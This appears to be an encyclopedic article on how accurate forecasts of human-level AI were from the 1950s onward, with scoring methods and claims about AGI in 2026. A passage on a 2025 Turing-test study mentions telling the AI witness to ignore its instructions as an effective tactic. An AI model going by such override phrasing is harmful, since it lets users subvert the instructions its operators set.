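# Forecasts of machine intelligence from the 1950s to the 2000s and how accurate they were

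## What these forecasts claim and how they can be scored

Since Alan Turing published his paper on thinking machines in 1950, scientists, critics and futurists have predicted when a computer will match the human mind. The dates they named in the twentieth century passed without such a computer. Many people conclude that AI forecasters are habitually optimistic and that today's dates should be pushed back. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined this conclusion for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, by reviewing the old forecasts and several histories of the field. He found over-optimism in the early decades, but also that later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known examples.

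A timeline forecast is a prediction of when machines will have a given ability. That ability is usually human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. Forecasters have also used other definitions, some far more demanding.

### One forecast taken apart

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

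Good named an ability, a deadline and, roughly, a probability. The horizon, the number of years between the making of a forecast and the date it names, was 35 years. He did not give a test specifying which activities count, who compares the machine with the cleverest man, and what result settles the matter. Judging by a stated test whether a forecast came true is called resolution. The missing test does not matter in Good's case, because no machine came close to his description by the end of 2000. It would matter if machines were close to meeting it, as some people think they are in 2026.

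The miss counts only a little against Good. "More probable than not" covers any probability above 50%, and someone who gives 60% to each of ten separate events should expect to be wrong about four of them. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, cannot be measured from a single forecast. The Brier score can be calculated for one forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If Good meant 60%, his forecast scores 0.36. A forecast of 95% would have scored 0.90, and one of 20% would have scored 0.04.

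Averaging such scores works well for rain or elections, where new events keep coming. Nearly all forecasts of human-level AI concern a single event, so if a hundred people expected it by 2000, all their forecasts are checked against the same outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

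The ability being predicted is the part of a forecast that needs the most careful definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Part of that 69-year gap is real, since automation also requires employers to install the machines, and part comes from how the question was framed. An engineer who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different things.

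### By, about, not before

Good kept changing both the date and the form of his forecast. The 1965 version has the form "by year X", so it is correct if the machine appears at any time before the deadline and wrong only if the deadline passes without one.

A forecast that something will happen "about year X" can be wrong because the event comes too early or too late. In 1962 Good guessed that an explosive, machine-driven growth of science would start in 1978, and in 1970 he predicted the ultraintelligent machine for "c. 1994 ± 10". The 1970 forecast gives a range, 1984 to 2004, so anyone could score it once 2004 was over. The 1962 guess has no range, so a scorer has to decide whether 1985 would have been close enough.

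A forecast that something will not happen before a given year comes true if it never happens. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. The estimate could be proved wrong only if machines did so before 1980. Licklider treated 1980 as a rough date of arrival and planned around it, though he added that the years left might be "10 or 500". Readers just as easily take "not before" to mean "about", but the two kinds of forecast need different scoring.

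Other forecasts are worded so that they are almost impossible to score. In 1959 Good gave a "really useful artificial brain" 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means 1972 to 1989. But his estimate was conditional on someone building it within a hundred years. Read strictly, that condition stays open until 2059, and if nobody has built one by then, the dates can't be scored. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that the work would take "five to 500 years". The upper limit falls in 2477, so no one alive when he said it could live to see whether it was too early.

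### Booms and winters

Optimism about AI rose and fell several times over the period, and the forecasts changed with it. Muehlhauser places the peak of hype between 1956, when the Dartmouth Conference launched AI as a field, and 1973. Some of the earliest researchers thought that machine intelligence might take only a couple of decades.

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest after AI has disappointed expectations. Several histories start the first one near 1973, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, cut its AI spending and a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support at all but two universities. But Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook, date the "dose of reality" from 1966, and Nils Nilsson, who took part in the early work, counted roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". Muehlhauser's sources do agree that by the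 early to mid 1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the general problem was.

The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. One, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser judges that the excitement was about profitable narrow programs, not human-level AI, so it is probably a mistake to treat the boom as a second round of failed human-level forecasts. The phrase "AI winter" dates from the boom. Drew McDermott used it in 1984 when he opened a panel on which senior researchers warned their colleagues against overclaiming.

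The AI winter still came, and Live Science's *12 game-changing moments in the history of artificial intelligence (AI)* dates it from 1987 to 1993. Research continued in the quiet years that followed. *Between the Booms*, a history of this period in Communications of the ACM, has the subtitle "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting." In the 1990s, a close-knit group of futurists, many of them in touch through mailing lists, also published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, while the field was out of fashion.

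Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, brought the next boom. People usually date it from the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition system, in 2012. For six decades, the computation used to train the largest systems had doubled about every 20 months. From about 2010, according to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), it doubled about every six months, and by 2022 Google's language model PaLM had used more than five million times as much as AlexNet.

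### Why every expired forecast was too early

Suppose that in 1970 five people each predict the year human-level AI will arrive: 1990, 2015, 2035, 2055 and 2080. If it has not arrived by late 2026, the first two forecasts were too early, but the other three could still be right. Someone who scores only the first two will report that 100% of the forecasts were too optimistic.

Here are the same five people under three possible arrival dates. A minus sign means that the forecaster named too early a year.

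| Year named | Standing in late 2026 | Error if arrival is 2028 | Error if arrival is 2035 | Error if arrival is 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | too early | −38 | −45 | −70 |
| 2015 | too early | −13 | −20 | −45 |
| 2035 | open | +7 | 0 | −25 |
| 2055 | open | +27 | +20 | −5 |
| 2080 | open | +52 | +45 | +20 |
| Average | | +7 | 0 | −25 |

If machine intelligence arrives in 2035, the group's forecasts will have no average bias. If it arrives in 2028, they will have been seven years too late on average, and if it arrives in 2060, 25 years too early. In all three cases, an observer in late 2026 sees only two misses, both too early.

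Some forecasts cannot be judged yet, and the gap this leaves in the record is called censoring. Until human-level AI exists, its arrival year is still in the future, so every forecast that named a year now past was too early (a negative error) and none can have been too late. This is true whether the forecasters were rash, accurate or timid.

The same scoring method also overrates skeptics. Anyone who predicted that machine intelligence would not arrive before 2000 is counted as correct, whatever their reasons and even if they had none.

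An expired date gives a minimum error, so whoever named 1990 was wrong by at least 36 years. Once more than half the dates in a complete group have expired, we also know that the group's median was too early, no matter when the machine arrives. In the table, that happens if 2035 ends without the machine. This test needs everyone's date, including the less striking late ones that nobody printed, and selection bias in the surviving collections makes a complete set hard to get.

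Censoring affects short-range forecasts as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions about AI, had settled 5 of its 11 entries by September 2026. It counted one hit and four misses and gave a success rate of 20%, which excludes the six open entries. The final rate will be between 9% and 64%, depending on how many of those six come true.

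### How far machines have come by late 2026

All of this assumes that human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), has not arrived, but by late 2026 some prominent people say it has. In September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Specialists interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disputed the claim.

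Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. One common definition requires a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human; OpenAI's charter similarly refers to most economically valuable work. Astra does extremely well on set problems. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts the system in unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. The test's organisers warn against treating a full score as proof of AGI.

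For jobs, the evidence includes Astra's reported score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared benchmark trends with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and found AI far less capable at the real work, with the gap widening. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects on different grounds that no machine yet drives in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot matches an eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). His objection is serious if "most human professions" includes drivers and plumbers, but much weaker if the definition covers only intellectual work.

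Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a more measurable standard in 2025. They split human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and scored machines against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so the best current machines would probably score at least that high.

The most demanding definitions compare machines with the best people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two of them. A "top-expert-dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will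 arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives the superhuman researcher somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027.

The main evidence behind the November forecasts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), took METR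 to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Elon Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, which amounts to a claim that Good's ultraintelligent machine exists too. He offered no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had worked out with Claude. By 27 November the proof had passed a series of independent technical checks, according to Inc. Russia, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it. Even if the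 proof stands, it is one astonishing result by a person and a machine together, whereas Good's machine would have to surpass people in all intellectual activities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid these results, so he too still treats AGI as yet to come.

This disagreement doesn't affect how most of the old forecasts score. Brockman and Huang place the arrival in 2026, so anyone who named 1980, 2000 or 2010 was too early even by their account. It does affect forecasts that named a year in the 2020s or later. If Brockman is right, the censoring has ended, the three open forecasts in the table were too late, and the five imaginary forecasters of 1970 were too late by nine years on average.

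## Predictions by the founders of the field, 1950–1970

Alan Turing made the earliest and most exact of the founders' forecasts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer play so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. The computer would need to store about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

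Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his predictions. He thought that computers were already fast enough and that engineers would manage the storage, so the remaining work was mainly programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write a billion digits, if they threw nothing away. The multiplication is correct, but he had no particular reason to assume sixty workers, and 120 would need only 25 years. He hoped it would be faster to build a machine like a child's mind and teach it.

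### Fifty years or a hundred?

Two years later Turing gave what looks like a much longer estimate. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think* (1952), a discussion the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January, he described a test in which a jury questions one hidden witness at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine, and the machine has to fool a considerable proportion of the jury. Max Newman, a mathematician on the panel, supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," according to the script in *The Essential Turing* (2004).

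In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses this answer to reject the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. She notes that the speakers were reading prepared remarks, so the figure of a hundred years was probably not a slip.

The two estimates are compatible because they concern different levels of success. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, explains in his introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that Turing meant to score the machine against the version of the game he began with, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The machine would pass if interrogators went wrong as often with it as with the man. The fifty-year forecast requires only a 30% error rate after a short conversation, which is probably an easier target.

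### Running Turing's test in 2025

In the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran an experiment close to the one Turing described. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one seemed human.

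The systems were three large language models (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In others, they also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and usually answers in fewer than five words. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator correctly chose the human.

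| AI system | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |

Turing's forecast requires interrogators to identify the human correctly no more than 70% of the time. With the persona, both models met this threshold easily, and interrogators questioning GPT-4.5 identified the human less than half the time. Without the persona, both models met it among the Prolific participants but narrowly missed it among the students, who could ask each other about campus life.

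Turing's 1950 forecast had come true by 2025, 25 years after the date he gave. It may have come true earlier. In 2014 the organisers of a contest reported that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had fooled a third of its judges. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, denies that Goostman passed the Turing test. She is right if passing means doing as well as a person, but fooling a third of the judges would be enough to fulfil the 1950 forecast. Other programs did much worse. Jones and Bergen cite three-way tests in which interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

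The 70% threshold is also easier to meet than it sounds. ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific participants, and with only 73 games, the gap could be due to chance. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI to be polite. Interrogators in 2000 would have had different expectations, and nobody can now run the test on them.

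Turing badly underestimated how large the machine would be. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even at one binary digit each, storing them would take 405 times the billion digits he expected. His idea of teaching a machine has held up better, since developers train language models on text instead of writing their rules by hand.

Critics of the Turing test have long complained that it rewards mimicry, and the 2025 games give them some support. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in just 12% of games. They rarely used the most effective tactics, such as saying something bizarre or telling the witness to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen reply that the machine had to seem more human than a real person in a direct comparison, and that superficial tricks alone could not achieve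 this. This is not entirely convincing, because a prompt largely about personality, slang and punctuation raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen accept that longer conversations, expert interrogators or rewards for accuracy might change the result. But these objections concern what the test measures. Turing's forecast came true on the terms he specified, which were average interrogators and five minutes of conversation.

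Turing's 1952 answer is harder to score. In his test, jurors who were not experts on machines questioned one witness at a time and could ask anything. Jones and Bergen tried a one-witness version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), and interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. If "no questions barred" only meant that jurors could ask anything, Turing was too pessimistic by almost three decades, which would make him the only founder to err in that direction. If he was thinking of hours of hard questioning, the forecast cannot be judged yet.

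Turing's forecast about educated opinion failed, because people who say that machines think still expect to be contradicted. In *Was the Turing test always meaningless*, for example, Ball takes Silicon Valley's claims that language models think like humans as a sign of how gullible people there are.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell could cite working programs in support of their predictions. In the mid-1950s, they and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. On 14 November 1957, Simon presented his joint work with Newell in a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The speech was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

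Simon told his audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". In a "visible future", he went on, they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) looks back at the speech and finds it striking how much such well-informed people expected within about ten years. But Simon put no date on the general claim. The ten years applied to four narrower predictions, which he based, according to the text in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, on how fast research was moving. By the end of 1967:

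- a computer would be world chess champion;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music to which critics granted considerable aesthetic value;
- most psychological theories would be computer programs, or verbal descriptions of how such programs behave.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. The usual candidate for the predicted theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that William McCune's program EQP proved in 1996. This fulfilled only half of Simon's prediction, because a mathematician had already thought of the statement that EQP proved.

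The music prediction has no clear test, because Simon did not say which critics had to approve, or how many. Before he spoke, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used a computer at the University of Illinois to compose a string quartet, and from the 1980s David Cope's software wrote imitations of Bach and Chopin that some listeners mistook for the composers' own work. Few people would claim that critics had accepted computer-composed music by 1967, but no one can name the year in which they did.

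The prediction that most psychological theories would take the form of programs, or verbal descriptions of programs, was wrong, but psychology did move in that direction. Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) treated the mind as a processor of information, and Newell and Simon's influential *Human Problem Solving* (1972) was built around programs that imitate human reasoning. Psychologists who studied personality, social life or mental illness mostly continued to work without programs. However, "verbal descriptions" is such a broad category that a generous judge could count much of later cognitive psychology.

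Simon later judged his own predictions generously. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport e-mailed him to ask for the source of the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not say how he had scored them. He could reasonably claim to have seen where computing was going when few others did, but the two predictions with the clearest outcomes took about four times as long to come true as he had forecast.

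The predictions met with some mockery at the time. *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, advises would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) identifies the writer as Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, and dates his letter to March 1958.

### "Any work that a man can do"

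In 1960, Simon made his best-known forecast, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often quote the sentence from a 1965 book, so the deadline appears as either 1980 or 1985. Machines could not do all the work that a man can do by either date.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the passage around the sentence is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that workers should do the tasks at which they have the greatest lead, or the smallest lag, relative to others. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as cheaply as a person and digs ditches twice as cheaply. If there are too few machines to do everything, it pays to use them for the accounts and leave the digging to people, even though machines dig more cheaply.

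Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. He also expected people to spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did that work.

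This context makes the social forecast much milder than the famous sentence suggests, but it softens the technical forecast less. Comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything, as in the example of the ditches, and Simon explicitly separated what machines could do "technologically" from what would make sense "economically". On the most charitable reading, he meant that machines could do each kind of work at some price, perhaps an absurd one. But no amount of money in 1980 would have bought a machine that could nurse a patient or run a building site. His list of jobs that would stay human has proved far more accurate than his date.

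### Good, Minsky and McCarthy

I. J. Good explained the first two of his dates. In 1959 he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to help design a better one. This would lead to an "explosion", after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and nobody would need to work.

In a 1962 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good argued that the main difficulty was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He thought a baby would cost many times more than the lizard, but that going from there to "the baby Newton" would take only a small further percentage. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and gave the cost as a power of ten, equivalent to between $50 million and $5 billion.

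Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good moved his central date for machine intelligence back 16 years, from 1978 to 1994. His 1965 forecast, which had a deadline of 2000, is roughly consistent with the 1970 estimate. All four of his forecasts were too early, although the 1959 one technically remains open because it was conditional.

Marvin Minsky, who helped to found the AI laboratory at MIT, was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016, but the forecast was not false, because he had said only that they might. In 1967 he was more definite. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that period ended between 1992 and 1997, when computers still could not reliably recognise a cat in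 a photograph.

The evidence about John McCarthy's expectations before 1977 is second-hand and suggests that he was optimistic. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled in 1988 that McCarthy had started the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy's estimate of "five to 500 years" is often taken as proof that at least one founder was careful, but Muehlhauser could trace it no further back than a 1977 article, by which time the early optimism was over. In that article, McCarthy said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 2006 he said that the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

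### The *Life* article

*Life* magazine attributed the most extreme forecast of the period to Minsky, who denied making it. Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", published on 20 November 1970, was about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to teach itself. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this a little hopeful, and that many of them said they would need 15 years.

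Minsky protested as soon as the article appeared. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that he wrote a rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computers at the time.

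Muehlhauser points out that Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that, with the right equipment, Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Darrach's reporting is too careless to be reliable evidence of anyone's exact words, so the quotation should not count against Minsky. But Minsky was not necessarily cautious. His own published estimate in 1967 was a generation. In 1997 he recalled sharing McCarthy's view that the work might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, though the earliest record of him saying so is from 1981. Darrach may have talked mostly to optimists when he reported that researchers wanted 15 years, since a 1972 poll found that only about a quarter of computer scientists in the field expected human-level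 machines within 20.

### Why they expected it so soon

The founders were confident because their programs could do tasks that educated people find difficult. The Logic Theorist proved theorems. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, compared its current position with its goal, looked for a step that would reduce the difference, and broke the problem into smaller goals when no single step was enough. McCorduck writes in *Allen Newell* that the two programs worked well enough to confirm an assumption as old as Aristotle, that reasoning is the highest part of human intelligence. On that assumption, machines that could already reason should soon be able to do the rest.

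McCorduck and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalled in 1983 that the young researchers had drawn the same inference from chess, believing that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human thought. Feigenbaum and McCorduck saw in hindsight that this was flawed, because many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

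Perception and common sense turned out to be much harder to program than logic. Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox. Claude Shannon had said something similar about pattern recognition in 1961.

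Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people use them without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and consciously. Programmers in the 1960s had to write down every rule, which was possible for a logical proof but not for recognising a face, because people can't state the rules they use to do it.

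Recognizing that the abilities people share with lizards are the hard part would not have been enough to get the date right. Good put nearly all the difficulty there 26 years before Moravec's book, and he still expected the whole job to take 16 years.

The paradox also doesn't explain why chess and theorem proving, which were supposed to be the easy part, took so much longer than ten years. They took longer because programs had too many possibilities to check. If a program has ten choices at every step, it can find a three-step proof by checking 1,000 sequences, but a twelve-step proof means checking a trillion. Programmers call this the combinatorial explosion. The early programs used rules of thumb well to cut the number of choices, but their success on short problems was little evidence that they could solve long ones. Newman had already said in the 1952 broadcast that the Manchester computer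 could analyse chess completely, but that it would take thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.

The founders also thought they had most of the hardware they needed. In 1961 Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the 704. On this view, only the programs were missing, and researchers had just shown that they could write programs quickly.

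### How the forecasts turned out

Muehlhauser thinks the early hype was real but that people exaggerate it. The *Life* quotation strongly supports this view. Simon's 1960 sentence supports it only in part, since its technical claim was as bold as it sounds. Muehlhauser's best evidence may be that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no indication of how soon researchers expected human-level machines. Those who expected a long wait had less reason to mention it. The forecasts below therefore come from a handful of outspoken people, and most are by Simon, Good or Minsky.

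| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | about 2000 | true by 2025, possibly by 2014 |
| Turing, 1950: people can speak of machines thinking without contradiction | about 2000 | false; still disputed in 2026 |
| Turing, 1952: no chance for a machine with no questions barred | not before 2052 | open, or already wrong if a five-minute test counts |
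| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | at least 29 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics value a computer's music | 1967 | no agreed test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs or descriptions of them | 1967 | false for most of psychology |
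| Good, 1959: really useful artificial brain, if built within a century | 1972–1989 | not built by then; condition open until 2059 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | false |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass us within our lifetime | none stated | cannot be false |
| Good, 1962: machine-driven explosion of science | 1978 | false |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine more probable than not | end of 2000 | did not happen |
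| Minsky, 1967: artificial intelligence substantially solved | about 1992–1997 | false |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | false |
| *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence (Minsky denied saying it) | 1973–1978 | false, but not safely his |
| McCarthy, 1977: five to 500 years | 1982–2477 | open |

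## Predictions by the field's doubters

While Simon and Minsky were promising intelligent machines within a generation, other people argued that the work would take much longer or could not succeed at all. These critics made different claims, though readers often group them together. A prediction of "not soon" is wrong if the machine arrives early. "Not by these methods" is wrong only if those methods produce the machine, so it can be right even if another approach succeeds a year later. An intelligent machine would refute "never", but nothing can confirm it, because one could always be built later.

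It is fairer to score critics on the particular tasks they said machines could not do, because the absence of human-level AI so far makes all of them look accurate.

### Never: the arguments from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He showed how to build a sentence that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules proved it, they would prove something false, so consistent rules can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true.

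In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no computer can be a complete model of the mind. He reasoned that a computer is a set of formal rules, so for any computer there is a sentence that it cannot prove but that a person can see to be true.

The weak step is the claim that a person can see that the sentence is true. To know this, we must first know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for a program as complicated as a mind. Turing had already answered a similar argument in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had shown that people are free of the same limits.

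Lucas's argument hardly works as a forecast. A computer that fails to prove one contrived sentence could still do every job in the economy. Lucas also said he would not count anything too complicated for his argument to cover as a machine, and by that definition no achievement by a computer could refute him.

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, used Gödel's theorem in a book published the same year to argue that machine intelligence is impossible. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading the book after four chapters, objects that Taube never explained how brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem. Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, because the words of two languages don't match one to one, and that computers can't have intuition. He was right that word-for-word substitution would not be enough, but his case against computer intuition again rested largely on Gödel's theorem.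 He seems to have denied that machines could learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers.

### Not soon: Shannon and Pierce

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth Conference and thought machine intelligence was possible. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But one machine imitating another usually runs much more slowly, and programmers would need an exact description of the brain, which nobody had. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which components work in groups and no single component has a simple function of its own.

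In 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to guide a search. He expected nothing spectacular in that time from simulated nerve cells, unless someone made a breakthrough in understanding real ones. Simulations then had a few thousand cells, and he believed the brain had ten billion (the modern figure is 86 billion). He thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

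Shannon's forecast about simulated nerve cells was correct, since they had produced nothing spectacular by 1983. His prediction of "remarkable advances" is too vague to score, though the expert systems of the early 1980s give it some support. He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative, because they extend the past in a straight line and can't foresee sudden changes.

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke at the same 1961 panel and began by admitting that he was no expert on computers. Pierce then described the limits of existing programs, and McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed that computers would stay as they were. Minsky said he would bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too.

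"These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" He lived until 2002, long enough to see machines read both print and a good deal of handwriting, though on computers much faster than a 704. Pierce had noticed that Minsky's bets lacked a deadline, but he gave no date either and said that he did not know what would happen, so he made no forecast that can be scored. He later chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the American government to stop funding machine translation.

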